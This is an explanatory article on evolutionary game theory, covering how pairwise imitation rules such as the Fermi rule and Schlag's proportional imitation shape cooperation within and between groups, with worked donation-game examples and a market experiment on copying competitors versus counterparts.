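# Imitation and the Evolution of Cooperation: Pairwise Comparison Rules and Learning from Inside or Outside the Group

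## Imitation, payoffs and groups: the basic ideas

Cultural evolution is change over time in the behaviours and beliefs that members of a population learn from one another. Examples of cultural traits include a way of firing pots and a habit of paying taxes honestly. Genes pass from parents to children, but cultural traits can also pass between friends or from a successful stranger to an observer. *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024) dates the mathematical study of the subject to two models that the geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published in 1973. From 1978, the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the human ecologist Peter Richerson added ideas from psychology, in particular biased transmission, which means that people copy some behaviours or individuals more readily than others.

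One simple bias is to copy people who do well. Evolutionary game theory gives a precise way to define doing well and work out the consequences. In a game, each player's payoff depends on the other players' choices as well as their own. Everybody in the population has a strategy, a rule for how to play, and strategies that earn more gain users at the expense of strategies that earn less. Biologists built the theory with payoffs measured in offspring, but the "evolution" in it is often a change in beliefs and norms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002). In this cultural version, the payoff is money, food or whatever else people care about, and a strategy spreads because people imitate it. Most theoretical studies of strategy change rely on imitation of this kind, according to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement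 learning paradigm* (2026).

Real strategies can be elaborate, but *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010) points out that most models treat only the simplest case, where a strategy is the same as an action. A person in these models is either a cooperator or a defector until they switch.

### Two games in which cooperation costs

In the donation game, two people each decide whether to pay a cost c so that the other receives a benefit b, where b is greater than c. A cooperator pays and a defector does not. With b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing. If a cooperator meets a defector, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator loses 1. A player saves c by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. This makes the game a form of the prisoner's dilemma.

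The game extends to a group if every member plays with every other member. Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, then take each person's payoff to be the average over all partners. In a group of N people with i cooperators, this gives

cooperator's payoff = b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c

defector's payoff = b·i/(N − 1)

A defector's payoff exceeds that of a cooperator in the same group by c + b/(N − 1). The first term is the cost the defector saves by not donating. The second arises because cooperators cannot donate to themselves, so a cooperator has one fewer cooperating partner than a defector does. The difference does not depend on i, the number of cooperators in the group.

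In the public goods game, each of g players puts either one unit or nothing into a pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor r, which is larger than 1 but smaller than g, and all g players split the result equally, whether or not they contributed. If n people contribute, a contributor earns n·r/g − 1 and a non-contributor earns n·r/g (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026, *When groups attract*). With five players and r = 3, each earns 2 if all contribute. If one of them stops, that person earns 2.4 and the other four drop to 1.4. A contributor gets back only r/g of each unit, here 60 per cent, so each player always earns more by withholding it, although the group as a whole earns less.

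Both games therefore create the same conflict between individual and group interests. Mesoudi's *Model 11*, a tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, gives the example of shared housing. People who never wash up spend less effort than their housemates and eat off the same clean plates, but if nobody washes up, the dirty plates pile up. In one large population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, cooperators always earn less than the average, so there are fewer of them in each generation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows for the prisoner's dilemma.

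### The Fermi rule

That argument compares averages over a whole population, which nobody can observe. A pairwise comparison rule asks less of people. One person looks at the payoff of one other person, the role model, and then either copies the role model's strategy or keeps their own. Several versions of the rule exist, and the most common is the Fermi rule:

probability of copying = 1 / (1 + exp[β(own payoff − role model's payoff)])

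If the observer and the role model earn the same, the observer copies with probability one half. The probability rises toward one as the role model earns more than the observer and falls toward zero as the role model earns less. The number β, the intensity of selection, sets how strongly the probability depends on the difference in payoff. At β = 0 the observer ignores payoffs and always copies with probability one half, while at a very large β the observer nearly always copies a better earner and nearly never a worse one. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, borrowed the formula from statistical mechanics, where it is called the Fermi distribution and the inverse of the temperature takes the place of β.

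The rule depends only on the difference between the payoffs, so it also works when payoffs are negative. In Mesoudi's tutorial, the chance of copying is instead the role model's payoff divided by the sum of both payoffs. That rule doesn't work with negative payoffs, so the tutorial gives everyone a starting payoff of 1 before subtracting any costs.

The observer copies only the role model's strategy. If the role model earned well because of generous neighbours, the observer does not gain those neighbours by copying. This hardly matters within a single group, where observer and role model have nearly the same neighbours, but it matters a good deal when people imitate members of other groups.

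### Looking inside and outside the group

Social psychologists use "in-group" for a group that a person identifies with. In the models, a person's in-group is simply everyone in the same group, and everyone else is out-group. In-group imitation means comparing oneself with a role model from one's own group and then either copying that person or not. Out-group imitation works the same way, but the role model comes from another group.

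The people someone imitates need not be the people they play with. In Murase and colleagues' model, people play only with members of their own group but can imitate people inside or outside it. *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation* (2025) instead lets people play alongside members of both groups but imitate only members of their own.

Out-group imitation also differs from the contests between groups that "group selection" tends to suggest. The review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* distinguishes cases in which one group conquers or outbreeds another from cases in which individuals copy the successful traits of other groups. Copying does not require anyone to die or migrate, but it affects strategies much as migration does, because a behaviour that existed in only one group now appears in another.

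### Two groups of ten

Suppose two groups of ten people each play the donation game among themselves, with b = 3 and c = 1 and payoffs averaged over the nine partners. Group 1 has eight cooperators and group 2 has two.

| | Cooperators | A cooperator earns | A defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 8 of 10 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Group 2 | 2 of 10 | −0.67 | 0.67 |

A cooperator in group 1 has seven cooperating partners out of nine, so its payoff is 3 × 7/9 − 1, or 1.33. A defector there has eight cooperating partners and does not subtract the 1, so its payoff is 3 × 8/9, or 2.67. The payoffs in group 2 are calculated the same way.

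Inside either group, a defector earns 1.33 more than a cooperator. With β = 1, a cooperator who compares with a defector from the same group switches with probability 0.79, and a defector who compares with a cooperator switches with probability 0.21. These two comparisons are equally frequent, so in-group comparison pushes both groups towards defection. This holds for any mix of the two strategies because the defector's advantage does not depend on the mix.

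When a defector from group 2, earning 0.67, compares itself with a random member of group 1, the role model has an 80% chance of being a cooperator earning 1.33. In that case the defector copies the cooperator with probability 0.66. Cooperation can therefore spread by payoff comparison, because a cooperator can earn less than the defectors in its own group but more than a defector in a poorer group.

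The other two times out of ten, the role model is a defector earning 2.67, the highest payoff in either group. A defector who sees this role model stays a defector, but a cooperator in group 2, who earns −0.67, would copy it with probability 0.97. An observer who looked at everyone in group 1 and chose the highest earner as a role model would always choose a defector. Comparison across groups helps cooperation here only because group 1 has few defectors.

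Looking at the other group also helps only because the groups differ so much in their number of cooperators. For a group 1 cooperator to out-earn a group 2 defector, group 1 must have more than 1 + c(N − 1)/b extra cooperators, which here means more than four. With seven cooperators against three, the two people earn exactly 1 each, and the comparison is equally likely to go either way. With five cooperators in each group, cooperators earn 0.33 and defectors earn 1.67, so defection wins whichever group one looks at.

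The best case for cooperation is a group of ten cooperators beside a group of ten defectors. Each cooperator earns 2 and each defector 0, so a defector who compares payoffs with a member of the other group copies cooperation with probability 0.88. But the new cooperator is still in a group with nine defectors, and earns −1 while each of them earns 0.33. Comparisons within the group therefore favor defection. The new cooperator's strategy may still spread through the whole group by luck. The probability that a strategy starting with one person spreads to everyone is called its fixation probability.

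Researchers look for the same conditions in real groups. According to *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, selection between groups requires that the groups differ in some cultural state and that this state spread unequally between them. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* describes the proposal that conformism and norms make people within a group behave more alike.

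### How often people look, and how much they care

The claim that people give more weight to members of their own group can mean two different things, and a model needs to keep them separate.

People who favor learning from their own group may compare themselves with its members more often. Murase and colleagues model this by making each update an in-group comparison with probability μ_in, an out-group comparison with probability μ_out, or a random change of strategy (a mutation) with probability ν, where the three add up to one. Or a payoff difference may sway people more when the role model is from their own group. The Fermi rule then needs two intensities, β_in for in-group comparisons and β_out for out-group comparisons. Murase and colleagues write them as σ_in and σ_out, as does *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (2023).

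The difference is clearest when one of the two parameters is zero. If μ_out is zero, people never see the other group, so they cannot copy it. If β_out is zero while μ_out is not, people still copy outsiders half of the time, whatever the outsiders earn. Suppose all twenty people in the example make one such comparison at the same moment. On average, both groups end up with five cooperators. The total is still ten, but the groups no longer differ, and that difference was the only thing that made observing the out-group useful for cooperation.

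With both intensities at 1, the two groups lose about 2.1 cooperators on average when everybody makes one in-group comparison, and gain about 1.7 when everybody makes one out-group comparison. Cooperation therefore grows at this first step only if out-group comparisons make up more than about 55 per cent of all comparisons. Doubling β_out to 2 lowers this threshold to about 38 per cent. However high β_out goes, the threshold stays above about 26 per cent, because greater sensitivity to payoffs cannot make up for too few out-group comparisons.

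These figures hold only for the starting position. A full round of out-group copying also leaves the two groups with the same expected number of cooperators, about 5.8 each when β_out is 1, and from there both kinds of comparison favour defection. Frequent out-group comparison therefore removes the differences between groups that allow it to favour cooperation.

Papers also define the rate differently, so comparing their numbers can mislead. In Mesoudi's tutorial, m is the probability that the role model comes from another group, and its default is 0.01. In *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022), m is the probability that a person draws the role model from the whole population, including their own group. In the example, each person has nineteen possible role models, ten of them outsiders, so even m = 1 in this second sense leads to an out-group comparison only 53 per cent of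 the time. This is just short of the 55 per cent that cooperation needs when both intensities are 1.

Murase and colleagues take the opposite extreme for most of their analysis and make out-group comparisons much rarer than in-group ones. Each group then has time to settle on a single strategy before anyone looks outside again, so an observer who does look sees either all cooperators or all defectors, and never a defector doing well among cooperators.

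## The Fermi rule in a single population

If each group settles on a single strategy before anyone learns from outside the group again, modeling the population requires the probability that this strategy is cooperation. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* gives the standard way to calculate it.

### One update at a time

The population in that model has N people, j of them cooperators, and everyone plays with everyone else. Each step draws two people at random, an observer and a role model. The observer compares their payoffs and copies the role model's strategy with the Fermi probability. Everyone's payoff then changes to reflect the new number of cooperators before the next step. There is no mutation, so a strategy that dies out never comes back, and eventually everyone plays the same strategy.

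If the role model earns 1 more than the observer, the observer copies with probability 0.525 at β = 0.1, 0.731 at β = 1 and 0.99995 at β = 10. If the role model earns 1 less, the probabilities are 0.475, 0.269 and 0.00005.

Most updates change nothing, because the two people already use the same strategy or because the observer decides not to copy. In a group of ten with five cooperators, b = 3, c = 1 and β = 1, a quarter of all updates have a defector as the observer and a cooperator as the role model. The defector then copies with probability 0.21, so the number of cooperators rises in about 5 per cent of updates. It falls in about 20 per cent and stays the same in the other 75 per cent.

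Szabó and Tőke brought the formula from physics into game theory before Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco did. Their 1998 paper, *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, put the players on a grid, where each one played with its four nearest neighbours and with itself, and then compared its total payoff with that of one neighbour. They included a noise level K, which is 1/β, in the formula to allow "irrational choices". They chose this updating rule partly because it suited their method of approximating the grid.

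Cooperators could survive on the grid because they formed clusters and mostly met each other. At K = 0.1, they died out only when a defector earned more than about 1.85 from a cooperator, while a cooperator earned 1 from another cooperator. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco's population has no neighbourhoods, so cooperators there cannot survive by clustering.

### The chance that one cooperator takes over

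Let Δ be a defector's payoff minus a cooperator's. The number of cooperators falls by one when a cooperator observes a defector and copies, and it rises by one when a defector observes a cooperator and copies. Chance picks these two pairings equally often, so only the copying probabilities matter for the ratio of the steps:

downward step / upward step = (1 + exp[βΔ]) / (1 + exp[−βΔ]) = exp(βΔ)

The simplicity of this ratio is the main mathematical attraction of the Fermi rule. It leads to the fixation probability in a few lines, which Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, set out in full. Write φ(j) for the probability that cooperators take over when there are j of them. Then φ(0) = 0 and φ(N) = 1. In between, φ(j) must equal the average of φ after one more update, because the update itself adds no information about who will win. So the possible gain from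 an upward step has to balance the possible loss from a downward step, which gives

φ(j + 1) − φ(j) = exp(βΔ) × [φ(j) − φ(j − 1)]

The first cooperator raises the probability that cooperators take over by φ(1), and each further cooperator raises it by exp(βΔ) times as much as the one before. These N increases sum to 1.

In most games Δ changes with j, and the additions have to be worked through one by one. In the donation game Δ is always c + b/(N − 1). With s = β(c + b/(N − 1)), the additions are φ(1), φ(1)·e^s, φ(1)·e^(2s) and so on, which is a geometric series, and so

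φ(1) = (e^s − 1) / (e^(sN) − 1)

The table shows the results for ten people with b = 3 and c = 1. In the last two columns, one person initially differs from the other nine.

| β | Defector copies cooperator | Cooperator copies defector | Lone cooperator takes over | Lone defector takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.497 | 0.503 | 0.094 | 0.106 |
| 0.1 | 0.467 | 0.533 | 0.051 | 0.170 |
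| 1 | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.0000045 | 0.736 |
| 10 | 0.0000016 | almost 1 | practically 0 | almost 1 |

The first row, β = 0, is neutral drift, where each individual's strategy has the same 1/N chance of taking over the population. At β = 0.1 an observer's decision is still close to a coin toss, but a lone cooperator's chance is halved because the small bias against cooperation acts at each of the nine steps. At β = 1 a lone cooperator's chance is about one in 220,000, and even nine cooperators with a single defector take over only 26 per cent of the time.

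A lone cooperator needs more steps to take over a larger group, so a selection intensity that has a mild effect in a group of ten has a very strong one in a group of 100. With β = 0.1 in a group of 100, the cooperator's chance of taking over is 0.0000036, compared with 0.01 under drift alone.

A larger benefit b hurts cooperators because it widens the payoff gap between them and defectors, and imitation depends only on that gap. Raising b from 3 to 30 at β = 0.1 lowers a lone cooperator's chance of taking over from 0.051 to 0.007, even though a group of ten cooperators would earn far more.

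If rare mutations keep reintroducing the lost strategy, and each mutant's strategy either spreads through the group or disappears before the next mutation, the group switches between full cooperation and full defection. The two fixation probabilities also determine how much time it spends in each state. Traulsen and Hauert find that a lone defector's chance of fixation is e^(s(N−1)) times a lone cooperator's, which is 3.3 times at β = 0.1. If mutations in the two directions are equally likely, the group of ten cooperates about 23 per cent of the time at β = 0.1 and about six millionths of the time at β = 1.

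### Weak selection and the one-third rule

Many results in this field hold only under weak selection, where β is so small that payoffs barely disturb the drift. The fixation formula then becomes a straight line in β, which for the donation game is

φ(1) ≈ 1/N − β(N − 1)(c + b/(N − 1)) / (2N)

With ten people and β = 0.01, the approximation gives 0.094, which matches the exact formula to three decimals. At β = 0.1 it gives 0.040 instead of 0.051, and at β = 1 it gives −0.5, which is not a possible probability. The approximation is accurate only when Nβ is small, so whether selection counts as weak depends on population size as well as β.

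In the donation game, cooperators earn less than defectors at every j. The approximation is more interesting in a coordination game, where each strategy earns more than the other once enough people use it. Suppose people can hunt stag or hare. Two stag hunters earn 5 each, a stag hunter paired with a hare hunter earns 0, and a hare hunter always earns 1. In a large population, stag hunters earn more than hare hunters when they make up more than a fifth of it. Below that they earn less, so a lone stag hunter starts at a disadvantage.

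Under weak selection, the lone stag hunter still has a better chance than 1/N. The payoff difference at j newcomers affects the addition φ(j + 1) − φ(j) and every later one, so it counts with weight N − j. The early stages of the invasion therefore matter most. The average share of newcomers under these weights is about one third, so the newcomer's chance depends on which strategy earns more at that share. Traulsen and Hauert state the resulting one-third rule: in a large population under weak selection, a newcomer in a coordination game has a better than 1/N chance of taking over if its strategy starts to earn more than the established one at a share below 1/3.

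Here stag hunters need 1/5 of the population to get ahead, so a lone stag hunter is more likely to take over than it would be under neutral drift. If hares were worth 2, stag hunters would need 2/5, and a lone stag hunter's chance of taking over would be below the neutral value of 1/N. A lone hare hunter among stag hunters would also have a chance below 1/N, since hare hunters would need 3/5, but the stag hunter's chance would be higher. Traulsen and Hauert show that under the Fermi rule, in a large population, this ranking depends only on whether the share stag hunters need is below one half. This holds at every β.

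The one-third rule fails as β grows. With 100 people and hares worth 1, a lone stag hunter's chance of taking over the population is 0.0126 at β = 0.01, compared with 0.01 under drift. At β = 1 the chance is about 0.000003, because observers respond so strongly to payoffs that the first twenty conversions to stag hunting are very unlikely.

### Strong selection

When β is very large, even a tiny payoff difference determines whether the observer copies, and chance affects only how long the process takes. In the donation game, defectors then always take over the population.

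In a snowdrift game it pays to do the opposite of the other player, so each strategy does well while it is rare, and in an infinite population the two would coexist forever. A finite population always ends up with only one of them. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco studied a snowdrift game with 20 players in which cooperators and defectors earn the same when nine players cooperate. They found that the starting share of cooperators hardly mattered if it was between a quarter and three quarters. Cooperators then took over with a probability of about 15 per cent at β = 0.05 and about 2 per cent at β = 0.1. But the time until one strategy takes over grows exponentially with both the population size and β, as Traulsen and Hauert point out, so in a large population this may never happen in practice.

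### How much depends on the exact formula

No known law requires copying to follow this curve, so it is reasonable to ask how many conclusions would hold under a different one. The usual comparison is with the Moran process, a model from population genetics in which, at each step, one person reproduces with a chance proportional to fitness and the offspring replaces a random member of the population. If fitness is 1 + β × payoff, the ratio of downward to upward steps is the defector's fitness divided by the cooperator's, which for small β is almost the same as exp(βΔ).

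In the group of ten, the lone cooperator's fixation probability at β = 0.01 is 0.0941 under both the Moran process and the Fermi rule. At β = 0.1 it is 0.0532 under the Moran process and 0.0511 under the Fermi rule. At β = 1 the lone cooperator, who earns −1, has a fitness of zero in the Moran process and can't reproduce, and for larger β its fitness would be negative. The Fermi rule has no such upper limit on β. If fitness is exp(β × payoff) instead, the two processes have the same fixation probabilities at every β.

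In *Universality of weak selection*, Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010) worked out how far this agreement goes by expanding the fixation probability in powers of β for any pairwise comparison rule in which the copying probability rises smoothly with the payoff difference. The copying-probability curve affects the first- and second-order terms only through its slope at equal payoffs divided by its height there, so changing the curve is equivalent to changing β. Differences between pairwise rules begin at the third order. Moran processes agree with each other and with pairwise rules to first order but generally not to second order, where the payoffs themselves matter as well as the differences between them.

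The result does not cover every copying rule. Wu and colleagues give the example of a copying probability of 1/(1 + exp[−x³]), where x is β times the role model's payoff advantage. This curve is flat at equal payoffs, so the first-order term vanishes and the one-third rule no longer holds in general. Rules that never copy an equal or worse earner have no weak-selection limit, because no value of β reduces them to drift. *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics* (Huang, Chen and Wang, 2018) describes the rescaling in terms of payoff functions. Some functions act like a larger β, some act like a smaller one, and a decreasing function reverses selection.

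The time a takeover needs varies more between update rules. Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, calculated that under drift a lone newcomer who takes over a population of N does so in 2N(N − 1) updates on average with the Fermi rule, and in half as many with the Moran process. For ten people that is 180 and 90. The factor of two only reflects how updates are counted, but the first-order corrections in β also depend on N differently, and Wu and colleagues found no simple rescaling of β that makes the times agree beyond first order.

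A lone cooperator who takes over needs, on average, exactly as long as a lone defector who does, at every β, even though the defector is far more likely to succeed. The rare cooperators who succeed are the ones who had an unusually quick run of luck. A strategy that always earns more can need more time to take over than a neutral one if its advantage shrinks as it spreads.

### Schlag's proportional imitation rule

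The Fermi rule came from physics, and researchers then studied its consequences. The economist Karl Schlag instead looked for the best rule an individual could use. *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (Schlag 1996, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1998) models people who repeatedly choose among actions with uncertain payoffs and know the lowest and highest payoffs possible. Between choices, each person sees one other person's action and latest payoff, and remembers nothing from earlier rounds.

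Schlag asked for a rule that never lowers a person's expected payoff, whatever the actions turn out to be worth. He proved that such a rule must do two things. It must only ever switch people to the action they have just observed, since any action they haven't observed might be worse. And if two people with different actions observe each other, the difference between their probabilities of switching must be proportional to the difference between their payoffs. The best rules are those with the steepest slope, which is 1 divided by the width of the payoff range. Among them Schlag preferred proportional imitation:

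probability of copying = (role model's payoff − own payoff) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff)

if the role model earned more, and zero otherwise. No other rule in the best class avoids copying worse earners, and none makes people switch less often.

The obvious alternative is to copy whenever the other person earned more. Schlag showed that this can favour the worse action when payoffs involve luck. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 10. A safe action always pays 4, and a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.45 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 4.5. A safe player who observes a gambler switches 45 per cent of the time, and a gambler who observes a safe player switches 55 per cent of the time, so the population drifts towards the safe action. Under proportional imitation, safe players switch with probability 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 and gamblers with probability 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22, so the gamble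 spreads.

The Fermi rule does not meet Schlag's condition exactly. When two people observe each other, the difference between their switching probabilities is tanh(βd/2), where d is the difference between their payoffs. This is nearly proportional to d when βd is small and levels off when βd is large. In the example, the gamble spreads under the Fermi rule if β is below about 0.45. At higher β, observers treat a win of 6 and a loss of 4 as almost equally convincing, and the safe action spreads because losses are more common.

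Schlag also showed what happens when everybody uses the optimal rule. In a large population, each action's share then changes by

change in share = share × (its payoff − average payoff) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff)

which is a version of the replicator dynamics, the standard equation of evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy grows in proportion to how far it is above average. The Fermi rule leads to the same place. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco found that the share x of cooperators in a very large population changes at the rate x(1 − x)·tanh[β(cooperator's payoff − defector's payoff)/2], and for small β this is the replicator equation at a different speed. For the donation game with c = 1 and β = 1, the cooperators' share falls from a half to one per cent after each person has been the observer about ten times. The benefit b does not appear anywhere in that calculation, because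 in a very large group everybody receives nearly the same donations.

Schlag's result also depends on several conditions. In *Which one should I imitate?*, Schlag (1996) reports that a variant of the proportional rule does better if people see two others instead of one. If people know the average payoff of each action, so that luck plays no part, it is best to copy whenever the other person earns more. Most importantly, the proportional rule is optimal only for an individual who takes other people's behaviour as given. In a donation game among ten people who all follow it, nobody ever copies a cooperator, and earnings fall from up to 2 each to nothing.

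### Two objections to the Fermi rule

It seems strange that a rule about learning from success should make people copy someone who earns less.

Schlag's condition concerns only the difference between the two switching probabilities. Under one rule in his best class, people switch more readily the less they earn, regardless of the role model's payoff, so they often copy people who earn less. This rule raises expected payoffs just as fast as proportional imitation, though with more switching back and forth, so copying worse earners is no sign that a rule performs badly. Under the Fermi rule, switches from the better-paying strategy to the worse-paying one are always less common than the reverse, as long as luck plays no part in payoffs.

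In this model, a lone cooperator has a chance of taking over only because people sometimes make the mistake of copying someone they can see is doing worse. Under proportional imitation, that chance is exactly zero in a group of any size. A positive fixation probability for cooperation in a single population therefore measures how often people make this mistake, not a benefit of cooperating.

The Fermi rule's probability of one half at equal payoffs is also arbitrary. Wu and colleagues discuss a variant in which people hesitate to copy someone who earns the same as they do. Hesitation slows the process and makes the outcome more sensitive to payoffs. For very hesitant people under weak selection, the added sensitivity is the same as from nearly doubling β.

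The other objection is that β has no natural scale. Altrock and Traulsen note that multiplying all payoffs by a number has the same effect as multiplying β by it, so β = 1 with payoffs in euros is equivalent to β = 0.01 with the same payoffs in cents. Because only the payoff difference counts, an observer who earns 1 is as likely to copy a role model who earns 2 as an observer who earns 1,001 is to copy a role model who earns 1,002, which is hard to believe of real people.

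β is easy to misjudge because its value depends on whether payoffs are totalled or averaged. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco total them over all partners. Their prisoner's dilemma with 20 players is a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, with 2 added to every payoff, and they describe β = 0.01 as very weak selection. If payoffs are averaged over the 19 partners, the same process has β = 0.19. With either convention, a lone cooperator takes over the population with probability 0.0036, compared with 0.05 under neutral drift. Whether selection is weak depends on the product of β, the payoff difference and the population size.

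Schlag's rule does have a scale, because its slope depends on the range of possible payoffs, and we can use that scale to choose β. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, payoffs lie between −1 and 3, and for small payoff differences the Fermi rule has the same slope as proportional imitation when β = 0.5. A lone cooperator in the group of ten would then take over with probability 0.0012. This β is only a benchmark, because people need not use the best slope, and experiments would have to show which β, if any, describes them.

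### What imitation in one population cannot reach

Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, prove that if every defector earns more than every cooperator whenever both are present, cooperators make up at most half the population on average in the long run. The result covers processes in which people change strategy only by comparing payoffs that members of the population currently earn, including the Moran process and the Fermi rule with any β. It allows people to differ in how much they contribute and earn, and assumes that random mutations keep both strategies in play without favouring either.

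The proof compares the process with a copy of it in which everyone always earns the same. In the copy the two strategies are interchangeable, so each has half the population on average. The real payoffs make every switch to defection more likely and every switch to cooperation less likely. Foster and colleagues show that these changes cannot increase cooperation later, because under equal payoffs starting with more cooperators never leads to fewer of them. The real payoffs can therefore only lower the average share of cooperators from one half.

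This result is unsurprising for a donation game, where cooperation is a sacrifice, but the theorem also covers games where cooperation benefits the cooperator. Take a public goods game with eight players and a multiplier of 12. Each unit that a player contributes returns 1.5 units to that player, so contributing is profitable whatever the others do. But the other seven players also receive 1.5 units each, so someone who contributes nothing is always exactly one unit ahead of someone who contributes one. People who use the Fermi rule see only that they are behind, and they stop contributing. The multiplier cancels out of every comparison, so raising it to 100 would not change the result.

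Foster and colleagues compared this with introspection dynamics, in which people compare what they earn with what they would earn by switching strategy, and with aspiration dynamics, in which they compare it with a target. For groups of two to eight players, they calculated the long-run outcome under 28,000 parameter combinations for each of the two imitation processes, and cooperation never exceeded one half. When the multiplier was larger than the group, cooperation exceeded one half in 90 per cent of combinations under introspection and 90 per cent under aspiration. It never did so under either process when the multiplier was smaller than the group, which made contributing a sacrifice. Considering one's own prospects instead of other people's payoffs therefore raises cooperation above one half only where contributing already benefits the contributor. Simulations with up to 100 players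 gave the same pattern, although the margin above one half under aspiration shrank as groups grew.

The theorem requires every defector to earn more than every cooperator. This is always true inside one group that plays the donation game together. It was false for the two groups of ten in the earlier example, where a cooperator in the first group earned 1.33 and a defector in the second earned 0.67. It can also be false on Szabó and Tőke's grid, where a cooperator inside a cluster may earn more than a defector surrounded by other defectors. With K = 0.5, cooperators took over the entire grid as long as a defector earned less than about 1.27 from each cooperator, partly because cooperators earned an extra point by playing with themselves.

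## Watching competitors or watching counterparts: a market experiment

Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2005), in *Imitation*, ran an experiment with 162 people in Bonn to test whether people who copy outsiders end up behaving differently from people who copy their own group. They used a market game, which separates the effects of self-interest and in-group imitation. In a donation game, both lead to defection, so an experimenter who sees people defect cannot tell whether they copied someone or worked out what suited them. In a market with a few firms, copying competitors leads to a higher output than self-interest does.

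### Three firms and five outputs

In a Cournot market, a few firms each decide how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. This experiment had three firms with no production costs, and the price was 120 minus total output. Each player produced 20, 23, 30, 36 or 40 units and earned the price for each unit.

If all three produce 20 units, each earns 1,200 points, the most they can earn as a group. Producing 20 is therefore the cooperative choice for the firms, though their customers would rather they made more. A player who makes 40 while the others make 20 earns 1,600, so each player is tempted to produce more. At 30 units each, everyone earns 900 and nobody can gain by changing alone, which makes this the Nash equilibrium. At 40 units each, the price falls to zero, which equals the cost of production, and nobody earns anything. Economists call this the Walrasian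 outcome, after Léon Walras, and expect it in markets with so many firms that no single one affects the price.

Suppose the whole population produces the same amount and then one player changes. In the table, competitors are the other two players in that player's market, and counterparts are players in other markets, where nothing has changed.

| Everyone produces | One player moves to | The mover earns | Competitors earn | Counterparts earn |
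|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 | 1,200 |
| 30 | 40 | 800 | 600 | 900 |
| 40 | 30 | 300 | 400 | 0 |

In the middle row, the mover raises the market's total output from 90 to 100, which lowers the price from 30 to 20. The mover's payoff falls from 900 to 800, but its competitors' payoffs fall further, to 600. A competitor who compares its 600 with the mover's 800 has a reason to copy the move, even though it left the mover worse off. A counterpart in another market, who earns 900, has no reason to copy it.

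This happens because all three firms in a market sell at the same price. As long as that price is above zero, whoever sells the most earns the most, much as a defector always earns more than the cooperators in its own group. The bottom row shows the reverse case, in which a player who cuts output from 40 to 30 earns less than its competitors, who therefore ignore it, but more than its counterparts, who earn nothing and so have reason to copy it.

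### Who saw whom

The computer divided the players into populations of nine and gave each player a letter, X, Y or Z, which they kept for all 60 rounds. In every round it formed three new groups, each with one X, one Y and one Z. Players chose among five actions labelled A to E. They knew that their earnings depended on their own action and those of the other two people in their group. They also knew that the rule linking actions to earnings never changed, but they did not know what it was. The instructions did not mention firms, quantities or prices.

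After each round, players learned their own earnings and some further information that depended on the treatment:

- In GROUP, they saw the actions and earnings of the two competitors they had just faced.
- In ROLE, they saw the actions and earnings of the two players with the same letter in the other groups.
- In FULL, they saw all of this and the average earnings of the nine players.

The letters did not affect payoffs, but they gave each player two counterparts who had just faced the same problem against different people. GROUP allowed only in-group imitation, ROLE allowed only out-group imitation, and FULL allowed both. Each treatment had 54 players in six separate populations.

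In the donation game, out-group imitation helped cooperation when one whole group had settled on cooperating and outsiders could see how well its members did. In the market experiment, groups broke up after every round. Three players who all happened to produce 20 would earn 1,200 each, and their counterparts might copy them, but the three would usually be in different groups in the next round. In this design, out-group imitation can keep output from climbing above the Nash level but has little chance of lowering it to the cooperative level.

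### Imitate the best

Fernando Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, studied firms that "imitate the best". Each firm adopts whichever output earned the most in the last round, among its own and its competitors'. This resembles the Fermi rule with a very large β, except that each firm looks at everyone in view instead of one randomly drawn role model. Vega-Redondo proved that such firms end up at the Walrasian outcome. Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended the result to other games, including those where people compete for a prize or draw on a shared resource.

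Schlag's learners, who switch with a probability proportional to the payoff gap, end up at the Nash equilibrium of the same game. The two theories differ in how people imitate, and also in whom they imitate, since Schlag's learners observe people who play against other opponents. Apesteguia and colleagues worked out which difference matters. They considered every rule under which nobody switches to an action that did worse than their own and everyone has some chance of switching to the best action they saw. These rules include "imitate the best" and a version of Schlag's rule for people who see two others.

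Imitation alone does not determine where such a population ends up. Once everyone produces the same amount, there is nothing different to copy, so any output could last forever. Apesteguia and colleagues therefore assumed that players occasionally make a mistake and pick another action at random. With mistakes, no outcome lasts forever, but some last much longer than others. If mistakes have a probability of one in a thousand, an outcome that a single mistake can upset lasts roughly a thousand rounds, and one that needs two mistakes at once lasts roughly a million. As mistakes become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time in the outcomes that are easy to reach and hard to leave, which economists call stochastically stable.

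In GROUP, only the Walrasian outcome is stochastically stable. Suppose everyone produces 30 and one player moves to 40 by mistake. Both competitors copy. If these three players are in three different groups in the next round, each out-earns their new competitors, who also copy, and the whole population produces 40. A single player who drops back to 30 can't reverse this, because that player earns 300 while the competitors earn 400. Nobody copies, and the player eventually returns to 40.

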